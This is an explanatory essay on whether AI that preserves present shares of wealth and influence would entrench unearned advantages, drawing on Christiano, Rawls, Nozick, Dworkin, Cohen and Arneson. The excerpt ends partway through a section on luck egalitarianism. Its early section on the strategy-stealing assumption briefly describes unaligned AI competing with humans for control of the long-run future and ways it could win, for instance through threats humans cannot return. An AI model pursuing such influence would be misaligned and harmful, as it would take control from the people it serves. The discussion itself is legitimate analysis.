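# Unearned advantages of birthplace, parents and luck under AI that preserves present shares of influence

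## What it means to preserve present shares, and the objection to it

People differ greatly in how much power they have. A few own large companies or govern states, and most do neither. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what will happen to these differences once AI systems do most of the earning, investing, bargaining and fighting on people's behalf. One proposal is to leave the differences roughly as they are. Each person's AI would serve that person, and everyone would keep about the same share of influence over the future as before. This appeals because nobody would lose influence to AI systems, or to people who got hold of them first. The objection is that a large part of anyone's present share seems to depend on birthplace, parents and luck in the markets, and it is hard to see why such accidents should decide who controls the future.

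A person's *share of influence* is the fraction of all power over the long-run future that they hold through wealth, political power or other resources. The *baseline* is the distribution of shares when AI systems begin to preserve them. *Share-preserving AI* serves its users so that each keeps roughly their baseline share.

People's living standards can rise enormously while their shares stay constant. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on AI that replaces human labour, calculates what would happen if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double sixteen times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before the gift came to the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would not take long in an economy that doubles every few months. Everyone would then be comfortable, but the billionaires would still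 hold nearly the same share of wealth as before, which is what the dispute over shares is about.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea of keeping one's share comes from work on a different problem, competition between humans and AI. An AI is aligned, as the term is used here, when it tries to do what the people it serves want. An unaligned AI pursues something else. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how humans with aligned AI would fare if they had to compete with unaligned AI for influence over the long-run future. Christiano led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and later headed the Alignment Research Center.

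His example is a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans could divide their resources into 99 blocks, each as large as the unaligned AI's holdings, and give each block an equally capable aligned AI. Each aligned AI would copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence. Because all 100 blocks would be the same size and act in the same way, each would have an expected 1% share of the influence. The expected human share would therefore remain 99%, and humans wouldn't need a better plan than the unaligned AI's.

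The proof behind this is in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. For symmetric games, in which it makes no difference which player is which, Taylor proved that a coalition with at least k/(k + 1) of the players, where k is a whole number, can secure an expected share of at least k/(k + 1) if it knows how the other side chooses its actions. The coalition forms k groups, each the same size as the opposing side, and each group independently chooses its actions the same way the opponents do. Any players left over may do as they like. By symmetry, the opponents and each of the k groups have the same expected share, so the opponents can expect no more than 1/(k + 1). Christiano's example is the case where k is 99.

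Real contests for resources are less tidy than this. Taylor noted that the right move usually depends on a player's position, so a player may not be able to copy a rival's plan. Christiano's assumption fills this gap. It states that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of *flexible* influence, meaning influence that people can later use for whatever they decide they want.

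Christiano does not treat the assumption as obviously true, and his post discusses eleven ways it might fail. For instance, humans need food and air and want to stay sane, while an unaligned AI can do without all of these and may therefore threaten things that humans cannot threaten in return. In the comments, Christiano added that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. Joe Carlsmith has since raised the worry that good values compete poorly against values that aim only at growth and power. These doubts are serious, but they all concern influence shifting away from humans or from what humans care about. The objection about unearned advantages applies even if the assumption holds perfectly.

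### From humanity's share to each person's

The argument doesn't depend on who owns the 99 blocks. They are equal lots of resources, and the arithmetic is the same whether one person owns all of them or eight billion people own equal shares. Christiano's conclusion is about the split between humans and unaligned AI, not how humans divide the 99% among themselves.

Extending this to individuals requires assuming further that each person has an AI working only for them, and that all these AIs are equally effective per unit of resources. Someone who holds a fraction s of human resources at the baseline can then expect about 0.99 × s of everything later on. Someone who starts with a tenth of what humans own ends up with 9.9% of the whole, and someone who starts with a millionth ends up with slightly less than a millionth, so today's division carries over. If the AIs instead gave every person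 the same absolute amount of help, small holders could catch up.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano imagined such a world, with AI systems running companies and competing with one another while he just held an index fund, which owns a small piece of every large company. The fund's holder would keep a constant fraction of the market without doing any work, while a person with no savings would still own none of it.

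Taylor's result also offers small holders less protection than large ones. Her guarantee covers coalitions with at least half of the players, and she showed that no general guarantee exists for minorities. In her example, each player picks from a long list of options, and those who picked the most popular option split the whole prize. A majority bloc can choose an option at random and pick it together, while outsiders can only guess and end up with next to nothing. An economy in which everyone's AI respects everyone else's property is not much like that game, but the respect has to come from law or from the way developers build the systems, because symmetry alone will not protect someone who owns very little from a coalition of those who own a lot.

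Christiano presents all this as strategy and prediction, not as a theory of justice. In his 2014 essay *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, he suggested that AI might "crystallize" the distribution of influence, because owners can control machines in a way that no generation has controlled its successors. He opened the essay by saying that he was making no normative claims and was only trying to work out what is likely to happen. The 2019 post has a similarly limited purpose. Christiano explained in the comments that he meant the assumption as something to take for granted while arguing, for example, that some alignment scheme would lead to an acceptable outcome. Wei Dai, a commenter, responded that keeping one's influence is different from reaching an acceptable outcome, which requires a stronger assumption that also covers the universe and human values.

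When he recommends a world of this kind, he recommends it as a temporary arrangement. He told Patel that a world where AI systems compete on behalf of humans is certainly not the "first best world", but he prefers it to the other achievable ones because it decouples social change from technological change. AI may arrive within years, but people would want to take generations to decide what should eventually succeed present-day humanity.

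Anthropic makes a similar argument in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It would rather start from a diversity and balance of power "roughly comparable to today's" than risk a more centralized path, even one built on values that sound appealing now, because it is uncertain about what is good in the long run and cares about a fair, inclusive and legitimate process. This aim is looser than share preservation, since a balance among states, companies and movements can survive a good deal of redistribution among individuals. But the worry about centralization is also the strongest motive for preserving shares, because people who start changing shares on purpose may not stop at the changes that justice calls for.

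### What the baseline would look like today

There is no agreed measure of influence. The closest one with good data is wealth, which is what a person owns minus what they owe. If AI takes over most paid work, wages will give people little influence and property will give them a lot, so wealth is probably a better guide than income, which combines wages with income from property. Wealth is still a rough guide, since a president with modest savings has more influence than a wealthy dentist, and wealth figures leave out votes, military command and control over the AI systems themselves.

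*Global Economic Inequality*, the opening chapter of the World Inequality Lab's World Inequality Report 2026, reports that the richest tenth of the world's 5.6 billion adults own three-quarters of all wealth. The middle 40% own 23%, and the poorest half own 2%. Income is less concentrated, with 53% going to the top tenth and 8% to the bottom half.

Shares of influence are easier to picture in a world of ten adults, each representing about 560 million real ones.

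| People in the ten-person world | Wealth, each | Wealth, together | Income, each | Income, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The richest person | 75% | 75% | 53% | 53% |
| The next four | 5.75% | 23% | 9.75% | 39% |
| The poorest five | 0.4% | 2% | 1.6% | 8% |

(The columns rank people separately, by wealth and by income, so the same person need not be in the same row of both.)

Economists often summarize a distribution like this with a single number, the Gini coefficient. It is the average gap in wealth between two people, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person in a large population owns everything. In the ten-person world, the gaps across the 45 pairs add up to 757 percentage points. Counting each pair in both directions, and each person once against themselves, gives 100 comparisons with an average gap of 15.14 points.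 Average wealth is 10 percent of the total, so the Gini coefficient is 15.14 divided by 20, or about 0.76. The same calculation for income gives about 0.59.

AI that perfectly preserved shares would keep the first figure at 0.76 however rich the world became. Suppose total wealth grows a thousandfold. One of the poorest five, who had 0.4 units out of 100, now has 400, more than five times what the richest person owned at the start. The richest person now has 75,000. So far as wealth determines each person's say in how the ten of them use their world, the poor person has exactly as little say as before.

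The ten-person world understates real inequality because it treats everyone within a group as equal. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the top 1% own 37% of wealth. That is about half the wealth of the richest person in the ten-person world, who represents the whole top 10%.

Inequality looks smaller when measured by spending. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* finds that the ratio of the top tenth's spending to the bottom half's fell from roughly 20 in 2020 to 18 in 2025. The World Inequality Lab's ratio for income is 31, and the ratio for wealth in the ten-person world is almost 190. According to Fortune (2026), Paul Donovan, chief economist of the bank UBS, considers the broadening of the global middle a more significant trend than the small group at the top. He may well be right about living standards, but spending is a poor proxy for influence because people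 can't use money they have already spent on food and rent to influence anything.

Preserving "present shares" also requires choosing a baseline date, and that choice is not neutral. The World Inequality Lab reports that over the past three decades, the wealth of the bottom half grew by about 3.4% a year and that of billionaires by about 8%. If fortunes made during the AI boom follow that pattern, shares fixed after the transition will be more concentrated at the top than shares fixed today.

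### The objection

Complaints about freezing these shares became more common in 2026. *On Owning Galaxies* argues against the expectation that today's investors will own large parts of space, and finds no reason why an AI with humanity's interests at heart would preserve the "arbitrary distribution of wealth" of one moment. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticizes a more detailed scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which governments delay the development of AI far more capable than humans until 2040. The scenario is offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its epilogue, people can trade claims on distant galaxies for assets on Earth, so those who were wealthy before the transition come to hold much of the cosmos. The critic accepts that even the poor of that world would be rich by 2026 standards, and would consider humanity lucky to get there, but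 does not accept the permanent division.

Neither essay lays its argument out in steps. Put as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs as follows.

1. Present shares of influence depend heavily on birthplace, parents and market luck.
2. Advantages that come from these sources are undeserved.
3. An undeserved advantage gives its holder no claim to greater influence.
4. Share-preserving AI would make such advantages permanent and extend them to everything that civilization comes to control.
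5. So preserving present shares is not an adequate goal by itself.

Premises 1 and 4 are empirical. Premise 1 is a causal claim, and the word "heavily" is its weak point. The World Inequality Lab finds that the average adult in North America and Oceania owns more than sixteen times as much as the average adult in Sub-Saharan Africa. This gap makes a large effect of birthplace plausible but doesn't measure that effect, because the two populations also differ in many other ways. If most differences in wealth reflected effort and thrift, the objection would apply only to the remaining differences.

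Premise 4 is a prediction about systems that do not exist yet, and people disagree about whether anyone will build them. *On Owning Galaxies* expects AI either to keep the universe for itself or, if it truly cares about people, to ignore their old property titles. A commenter replied that companies are training models to follow a specification written for a good remote worker, which requires serving users and obeying the law, rather than aligning them to the moral good. Such systems could leave the existing economy in place simply because nobody had the time or the power to replace it. If the commenter is right, shares would be preserved by default, without anyone having chosen this as an ideal. How long they would then last depends on inheritance, saving and politics.

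Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, and both are moral claims that data cannot settle. The winner of a fair lottery has done nothing to deserve the jackpot, yet most people think the winner has a claim to it. Anyone who thinks the same of an inherited house or a lucky investment can accept premise 2 without accepting premise 3. The objection also needs premise 3, at least for influence over the future, and most of the philosophical argument is about whether that premise holds. Both premises also assume that individuals can hold shares of influence. Someone who believes the future belongs to humanity as a whole would reject private shares in it, whether or not anyone deserved them.

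Premise 4 is why the matter is more pressing here than in an ordinary economy. Premises 1 to 3 are just as true, or false, of a family fortune in 1926. But family fortunes get spent, divided, taxed and lost, while shares preserved by AI could last and could include whole galaxies.

The conclusion counts against anyone who would preserve present shares as a final outcome and call that outcome fair. It does not imply that present owners did anything wrong, and it is compatible with Christiano's own position, on which keeping shares steady is a way to get through a dangerous period with the important decisions still open. The premises also do not establish what the shares should be instead. Even if the richest of the ten has no special claim to 75%, it does not follow that each of the ten has a claim to a tenth, so someone who wants equal shares has to argue for them separately.

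## Rawls on advantages that are arbitrary from a moral point of view

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument that advantages of birth and luck are undeserved and that this matters for justice. The book first appeared in 1971, but the 1999 edition prints a text he revised in 1975, and some of the revisions affect how well his critics' objections work.

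Rawls's subject is what he calls the basic structure: the constitution, property law, markets and other major institutions that together determine what people can expect from life. He does not ask whether a particular person should have a particular sum of money. He proposes two principles for the basic structure. The first is that everyone must have the same basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience. The second is that social and economic inequalities must work to everyone's advantage and be attached to positions open to all. The first principle has priority, so a society may not make basic liberties unequal in order to raise incomes.

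### From natural liberty to democratic equality

The phrases "everyone's advantage" and "open to all" can each mean two things, which gives four possible systems. Rawls compares these systems by which accidents of birth and fortune each one allows to shape people's shares.

Natural liberty is the least demanding interpretation. No law keeps anyone out of a career, and markets determine what people get. "Everyone's advantage" here means only efficiency, which holds when nobody could gain without somebody else losing. A distribution in which one person owns everything passes this test, and so can serfdom, if no reform would help the serfs without making the landowners worse off. A competitive market reaches an efficient result, but which one it reaches depends on the property and talents people bring to it. Anyone who calls the result just therefore has to accept the way people came by those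 starting assets. Rawls attributes them to the effects, accumulated over time, of differences in talent, social circumstances that developed or stifled it, and accident. He thinks the most obvious injustice of natural liberty is that it lets factors "so arbitrary from a moral point of view" influence what people get.

Liberal equality adds fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their parents' class. This requires limits on the accumulation of wealth and schools that even out class barriers. If it worked perfectly, class would no longer affect people's prospects, but talent would still decide who gets rich, and Rawls sees no more reason to let the natural lottery of talent settle incomes than to let social class settle them. It cannot work perfectly while families exist, because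 parents affect how far their children's abilities develop, and even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a happy home.

One could also limit the effects of luck in talent but not in class. In the system Rawls calls natural aristocracy, careers are formally open, and gifted people may enjoy greater advantages only where these also benefit the poor. He thinks both positions that address only one kind of luck are unstable, because someone troubled by one kind will, on reflection, be troubled by the other.

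Rawls himself favors democratic equality, which combines fair equality of opportunity with the *difference principle*. Under that principle, some people's better prospects are just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the worst off.

| System | Influence of class of birth | Influence of talent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural liberty | Remains, apart from legal privilege | Remains |
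| Natural aristocracy | Remains, apart from legal privilege | Remains only where it benefits the poor |
| Liberal equality | Removed as far as the family allows | Remains |
| Democratic equality | Removed as far as the family allows | Remains only where it benefits the worst off |

Even democratic equality lets talent affect incomes. A gifted surgeon may earn more than a porter, provided the porter does better under that pay system than under any other. Rawls treats luck in later life similarly. He identifies the worst off as those with poor class origins, modest talents and bad luck during their lives, so people who have fared badly in the market are among those whose prospects the scheme must raise.

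### How the difference principle ranks arrangements

Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and only four feasible arrangements. The numbers stand for the income and wealth a typical member can expect.

| Arrangement | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Status under the difference principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Just, but both groups could do better |
| B | 12 | 20 | Just, but not the best |
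| C | 14 | 30 | The best |
| D | 12 | 60 | Unjust |

Someone who wanted the highest total would choose D. The difference principle selects C, although the gap there is much wider than in A. The worse-off group gets 12 in both B and D, but Rawls regards D's fault as more serious because the better-off hold more than is good for the others. Cutting the better-off group's expectations from 60 to 30 would raise the worse-off group's figure to 14. In B, further gains for the better-off would also help the worse-off.

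### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls warns that his remarks about arbitrariness only prepare the way for the argument proper, a thought experiment called the *original position*. In it, people choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, plan of life or generation. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Behind the veil, no one can tailor the principles to his own case, so people have nothing to bargain over and are all persuaded by the same arguments.

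These people do not envy one another, and they want as many *primary goods* as they can get, meaning things that are useful whatever one's aims, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. They start from equal division, since nobody can demand more than an equal share and nobody has a reason to accept less. But it would be foolish to insist on equality if some inequality left everyone with more. Those who stand to gain least can in effect veto any inequality, so it has to benefit them, a requirement Rawls calls the difference principle.

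Rawls also relates the choice to the *maximin* rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is better than that of any other. He admits that this is usually a bad way to decide, because it ignores probabilities. It makes sense when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. He thinks the original position comes close enough to meeting these conditions.

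One awkward consequence of the difference principle is that the justice of giving the rich another billion dollars could depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. Rawls replies that real societies do not face such choices. Where education is widely available and careers are open, inequalities tend to shrink, and he assumes that "great disparities will not long persist". In a preface written in 1990, he conceded that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity, and will probably never be as strong.

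### Three claims about starting places

Rawls makes three separate claims, and a person can accept any of them without accepting the later ones. He is easily misread as arguing directly from undeserved talents to equal shares.

1. Nobody deserves his or her starting place in society or in the distribution of talent.
2. Institutions may not simply let starting places determine shares.
3. Shares should be equal unless an inequality helps the worst off.

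Rawls treats the claim that nobody deserves their starting place in society as a fixed point of ordinary moral judgment. But he writes that "the natural distribution is neither just nor unjust", and that it is not unjust for people to be born into a particular position. Justice concerns how institutions deal with these facts. A caste society is unjust because it makes birth the condition for belonging to a closed and privileged class.

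Rawls gets from there to his claim about institutions by observing that people make institutions and can change them. Nobody has to justify one child being quicker than another, but a property law that turns the difference into a fortune is a human arrangement, and those who do badly under it can reasonably ask why they should cooperate with it. This seems right, but it leaves the answer open. Someone might reply that the law protects freedom, or that everyone above a decent minimum should keep what the market brings. The second reply is a mixed view, which keeps the equal liberties but replaces the difference principle with a high average plus a guaranteed minimum. Rawls himself says such views are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism, the view that institutions should maximize satisfaction.

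The claim about equal shares therefore needs a further reason for starting from equality, and the original position is supposed to provide it.

Rawls also considers the *principle of redress*, which holds that undeserved inequalities call for compensation. He accepts it only as one consideration among several, to weigh against raising the average standard of living or advancing the common good. His aim is to use undeserved differences for the common benefit rather than to eliminate them. In education, redress would favour spending more on less intelligent children, at least in the early years, so that children could compete on more equal terms. The difference principle permits spending more on the gifted only if this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured. Rawls adds that the decision should not be purely economic, because part of education's value lies in enabling people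 to enjoy their culture and feel secure in their own worth.

### Desert and legitimate expectations

A surgeon who has trained for ten years and worked nights will object that she deserves her salary. Rawls agrees that she has a claim to it but disagrees about its source. If the rules of a just system set a certain salary for surgeons, those who do the work have a *legitimate expectation* of receiving it, which others must honour. Her claim rests on those rules rather than on her moral worth, so she cannot use it to show that the rules should have set surgeons' pay so high.

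Rawls gives several reasons for not designing the rules to reward moral worth. Pay depends on supply and demand, and a singer does not become a worse person when audiences lose interest. Even rewarding effort would partly reward luck, because people with more talent and better options tend to try harder, and there seems to be no way to subtract their good fortune from their effort. Moral worth also cannot be the basis for principles of justice, because Rawls defines it as having a sense of justice, which presupposes those principles. He compares organizing a society to reward virtue with setting up private property in order to punish thieves.

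Rawls still accepts the ordinary sense of desert. When people say that a losing team deserved to win, they mean that it showed more of the skill the game calls for, and they aren't disputing who gets the cup. Rawls denies only that incomes should follow moral desert.

Legitimate expectations protect owners only where the system itself is just. Rawls illustrates this with gambling. After a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is, but only because people actually placed the bets. Nobody can defend a distribution by showing that fair bets could have produced it, since fair bets could have produced almost any distribution.

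### Nozick's objections

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how the arbitrariness of talents could support any conclusion about what people should own. He was a libertarian who thought holdings are just if they arose by just steps from a just starting point, whatever distribution results, but his criticism does not depend on that theory. He constructed several arguments that would lead from undeserved talents to a duty to cancel their effects, and found a flaw in each.

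Nozick considers three ways to argue from the arbitrariness of talents to Rawls's conclusions, and objects to each. The first is that people should hold only what they deserve, but Rawls himself rejects distribution according to desert. The second is that a distribution is arbitrary whenever an arbitrary fact helps to explain it. This would also count against the difference principle, which pays extra to people with useful talents as an incentive, though they did nothing to deserve those talents. The third is that holdings ought to be equal unless there is a moral reason for inequality, and undeserved talents provide none. Nozick allows that this argument is valid, but it assumes that equality is the normal condition, which a critic of Rawls would dispute. For example, someone who goes to one cinema instead of the one next door doesn't have to justify this unequal treatment to the second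 owner.

Nozick argues that arbitrariness by itself does not support equality. At most, it rebuts the claim that people deserve their talents and therefore deserve whatever flows from them. Even this rebuttal achieves little, because defenders of unequal holdings have other arguments. One is that what underlies desert need not itself be deserved "all the way down", so a painter can earn praise for a picture without having earned her eyesight. Another is that people can be entitled to things they do not deserve. If they are entitled to their talents, and to whatever comes from using them without violating anyone's rights, they are entitled to the proceeds even if they have those talents by luck.

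Nozick also points out that "arbitrary from a moral point of view" is ambiguous. It may mean that there is no moral reason for a fact to be as it is, or that nothing of moral importance follows from the fact. Which sperm cell reaches the egg is arbitrary in the first sense, yet a person with rights results. The objection to preserved shares has the same gap between its second premise, that advantages of birth are undeserved, and its third, that undeserved advantages give no claim to influence. For the objection to work, a morally arbitrary fact must be one that gives no moral reason by itself for a person to have more or less than others. The fact that nobody earned an advantage does not show that it is arbitrary in this stronger sense.

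### Replies to Nozick

Nozick is right about the logic, and the revised text of *A Theory of Justice* accommodates some of his points. In 1971 Rawls called the distribution of talents "a common asset", the wording Nozick quoted. The revised text changes this to "in some respects a common asset", and what people share is the extra benefit that comes from combining different talents. It also states that people have a right to their natural assets, under the liberty that protects the integrity of the person. Rawls can therefore grant that a surgeon is entitled to her skill, but he denies that this entitles her to a particular scheme of pay, property and taxation. He holds that people are entitled to whatever they acquire under fair rules, so the dispute is about which rules are fair, and Nozick assumes an answer when he moves from a right to one's talents to a right to their proceeds.

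The cinema example is also a weaker objection to Rawls than it seems. Nozick concedes that the demand to justify unequal treatment fits a modern government, in which a centralized process treats everyone and has no right to act on whim. Rawls is discussing something similar, a single set of coercive rules for a whole society. In notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021), a lecturer suggests a simpler argument for Nozick, that only people can be unfair and nobody treats a person unfairly if he fails for lack of talent. But lawmakers and voters are people, and they choose how much worse off a lack of talent will leave someone.

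Nozick raises a related objection to the veil of ignorance. If the people in the original position may not know anything arbitrary about themselves, he argues, they may not even know that they are rational, since their rationality also depends on which genes they happened to get. Impartiality is a better defence of the veil. The veil hides facts that would let people rig the principles in their own favour, and knowing that they are rational gives nobody an advantage because everyone in the original position is rational.

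Nozick objects that Rawls's theory credits everything valuable about a person to outside causes, which is hard to reconcile with respecting people as autonomous beings. Scheffler (2003), in *Distributive Justice and Economic Desert*, replies that a theory can reject distribution by desert and still give weight to individual effort and contribution. Rawls's account of legitimate expectations is one way to do this, since people who do the work receive what the rules promised.

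Scheffler has another defence, which Hurka (2014) restates and answers in *Desert*. On this view, what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, which suits criminal punishment, while the justice of an economic share also depends on other people. If so, Rawls can refuse to base shares on desert without claiming that people must deserve whatever makes them deserving, and Nozick's point about the painter does not count against him. The contrast may be too sharp, though, because some desert plainly depends on comparison with others. The fastest runner deserves the medal only because the others were slower.

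The veil does not by itself exclude desert either. Van Schoelandt (2021) compares John Rawls's original theory with a variant by Alexander Rawls that brings desert into the original position. The two theories differ on what else the choosers should know, but in both the choosers do not know their own place in society, so including desert would not restore the privileges of birth.

### What follows for a preserved baseline

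If nobody deserves their starting place in life, people with large shares of influence cannot defend those shares by saying they deserved their inherited money or fortunate upbringing. That by itself does not make it unjust to preserve present shares, because people could still be entitled to shares they do not deserve, or there could be good practical reasons for leaving shares alone.

Share-preserving AI closely resembles what Rawls calls the system of natural liberty, because it carries forward whatever distribution history has produced. In Rawls's theory, an owner who followed the rules has a legitimate expectation of keeping what she has only within a just scheme, and his just scheme includes inheritance and gift taxes whose purpose is "gradually and continually to correct the distribution of wealth". He permits inheritance when the resulting inequalities help the least fortunate and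 leave liberty and fair opportunity intact. So even a perfectly just distribution at the baseline date would not justify fixing that distribution, because its justice would depend partly on corrections that fixing it rules out.

The difference principle is a more demanding test. In the ten-person world, a person in the poorest five has 400 units once wealth has grown a thousandfold. Rawls compares this with the other available arrangements, and an equal division of the same total would give that person 10,000. The larger holdings of the rich would have to raise the prospects of the poor enough to make up the difference. Rawls justifies unequal rewards mainly as a way to pay for training, encourage effort and draw people into work where others need them. If AI systems do most of the work, these reasons lose much of their force, although rewards for saving and investment might still matter.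 The assumption that great disparities will not last also fails if AI keeps shares constant, and the case of the billion dollars and the penny is then no longer just an abstract puzzle.

Rawls also protects political influence separately from income. His first principle covers political liberty and requires that it have *fair value*, which means that people with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly the same chance of political authority, whatever their class. He thinks great private wealth destroys this, because its owners come to control public debate and then legislation. Since liberty has priority, a rise in everyone's living standards could not make up for the loss. This seems to be his strongest ground for condemning a preserved baseline, and it does not depend on the contested difference principle. But the argument has limits, because Rawls asks for widely dispersed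 property without requiring equal holdings, and someone who owns a distant galaxy and never affects anyone else may have little political power.

None of this rules out keeping shares steady for a while. Rawls accepts that people must usually choose among unjust arrangements and should then look for the least unjust. If the realistic alternative is a violent struggle or a seizure of power, the worst off may do best when shares stay as they are. Christiano favours such a world as a temporary arrangement for roughly this reason.

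Someone who sides with Nozick can reject most of this reasoning and still hesitate to accept present shares as the baseline. His theory protects holdings with a just history, a standard that present wealth, with conquest and slavery in its past, hardly meets. The theory also includes a principle for rectifying past injustice. Because the historical record is so poor, he suggests that some patterned rule of distribution might roughly approximate what rectification would require.

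The argument from *A Theory of Justice* concerns a single society whose members cooperate under shared institutions. It therefore applies directly to advantages from parents, talent and market luck within a country, but not to advantages from country of birth. In his later book *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls declined to apply the difference principle across borders.

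## Luck egalitarianism: which advantages count as luck

Unlike Rawls, some philosophers have tried to divide people's incomes into a part that comes from luck and a part that comes from choice, because the division seems to matter. Someone who lost his savings in a casino may be as poor as someone who grew up where nobody could save, but most people would think that only the second has a complaint about fairness.

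*Luck egalitarianism* is the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck rather than their own choices. If it is correct, it closes the gap between the second and third premises of the objection to preserved shares, because people with lucky advantages would have no claim to keep them at the expense of people with worse luck. The definition of luck determines how much of anyone's present share this affects.

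### Brute luck and option luck

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the central distinction, between *option luck* and *brute luck*, in "Equality of Resources" (1981). Option luck, he wrote, is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the gambler should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how other risks turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives going blind from a genetic condition as an example of bad brute luck, and buying a winning lottery ticket as an example of good option luck.

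Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If someone who goes blind could have bought adequate cover at a reasonable price but chose not to, the blindness is still brute luck, but the resulting poverty is option luck. Dworkin built a scheme for fair starting shares on this idea, using an imaginary auction and an imaginary insurance market.

He thought that the results of gambles should usually stand. People who live cautiously give up the chance of large gains in exchange for safety, so they can't fairly ask for part of the gains when someone else's gamble succeeds. *Egalitarianism, option luck* quotes a further reason he gave, that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers, and people who enjoy risk would then lose the kind of life they prefer. This is convincing for betting but less so for mountaineering, because a special tax on all climbers to compensate the injured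 ones would not stop anybody from climbing.

Many risks fall between brute luck and option luck. Suppose a farmer must choose between a field where cold has a 75% chance of destroying the crop and one where floods have a 70% chance. He picks the cold field and loses his crop. He could have avoided that risk only by accepting one nearly as bad, so his loss is mostly brute luck.

### Where Cohen and Arneson draw the line

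According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), Dworkin wanted shares of resources to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". He would let people become richer by investing instead of consuming, or by choosing more profitable work, but not by happening to have more talent. In practice, this meant compensating people for poor abilities and leaving them to bear the cost of their own tastes.

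G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argued that Dworkin draws the line in the wrong place. He imagined Paul, who loves photography, which is expensive, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul can't help finding fishing dull. Dworkin would give Paul nothing extra, since Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidize the photography, because Paul did not choose to have an expensive taste. He would refuse the same help to Louis, a character of Dworkin's who deliberately trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs. For Cohen, what matters is whether a disadvantage is bad luck or something the person is responsible for, and this applies to both tastes and talents. The test is whether the person could have avoided the disadvantage or could overcome it now.

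Cohen offers this only as an account of what equality requires, and he would limit it wherever it conflicts with other values. So someone can agree that being born to rich parents is brute luck and still oppose correcting all of its effects, for instance because doing so would damage family life.

Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, drew a similar line using a different argument. He imagines a decision tree for each person at the start of adulthood, with branches for every choice they could make, every result that might follow, and every later choice. He values each possible life by how well it would be expected to satisfy the person's considered preferences. People have equal opportunity if the most prudent path has the same value for everyone, as does the next most prudent, and so on. People who start with equal trees and become unequal through their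 own choices have no complaint.

Arneson saw that giving people equal decision trees is not enough, because some people are worse at seeing their options, calculating the consequences or resisting temptation. He thought society must make up for these differences too. In a 1995 postscript he mentioned guardrails at cliff edges and compulsory saving for old age, which help careless people much more than careful ones.

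Rawls does not need to decide which advantages count as luck, because the difference principle applies in the same way whether an engineer owes her high pay to talent, hard work or a lucky bet. Cohen found this refusal to reward effort hard to reconcile with Rawls's later claim that people must bear the cost of their expensive tastes because they had some part in forming them. It is odd for people to bear the full cost of tastes they partly control but earn nothing for effort they also partly control. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson agrees with philosophers who trace luck egalitarianism back to Rawls, but thinks they are wrong to attribute the view to him.

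### Two engineers

Suppose Tunde, born in Lagos, and Claire, born in San Francisco, are equally able engineers who work equally long hours for five years. (The figures are invented and leave out tax, interest and the cost of living.) Tunde earns $20,000 a year and saves a fifth of it, so he ends up with $20,000. Claire joins an AI company near her home, earns $120,000 a year and saves a quarter of it, which comes to $150,000. When she joined, the company let her choose between a $50,000 bonus and shares worth the same amount. She took the shares, and they rose a hundredfold. She now has $5.15 million, more than 250 times as much as Tunde.

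| Part of the gap | Amount | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Claire's higher pay, if she had saved a fifth of it as Tunde did | $100,000 | Brute luck |
| The offer of $50,000 in cash or shares | $50,000 | Brute luck |
| Saving a quarter of her pay instead of a fifth | $30,000 | Choice |
| The rise in the shares | $4,950,000 | Option luck |
| Whole gap | $5,130,000 | |

Claire earned more for the same work because she grew up near employers who could pay more, and neither engineer chose where to be born. She chose to be thrifty. Her shares were a gamble she could have declined, so the money she made on them counts as option luck. By this classification, birthplace explains less than 3% of the gap and option luck explains 96%, so a luck egalitarian who followed Dworkin would leave nearly all of the gap in place.

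That can't be right. If Tunde had also saved a quarter of his pay, he would have had only $5,000 more. Claire's thrift gained her $25,000 more than that because she was saving from a San Francisco salary. That $25,000 comes from choice and birthplace together, and we would need some rule beyond arithmetic to divide it between them.

### Gambles open only to some

A bigger problem with the $4.95 million is that nobody offered Tunde the gamble that Claire was free to decline. On Arneson's account, Smith and Jones have unequal opportunities if Smith can enter a lucrative lottery by walking across the street and Jones can reach a similar one only by a long trek across a desert. Anderson also describes the view she attacks as letting the results of a gamble stand on the assumption that everyone had an equal opportunity to run the risk.

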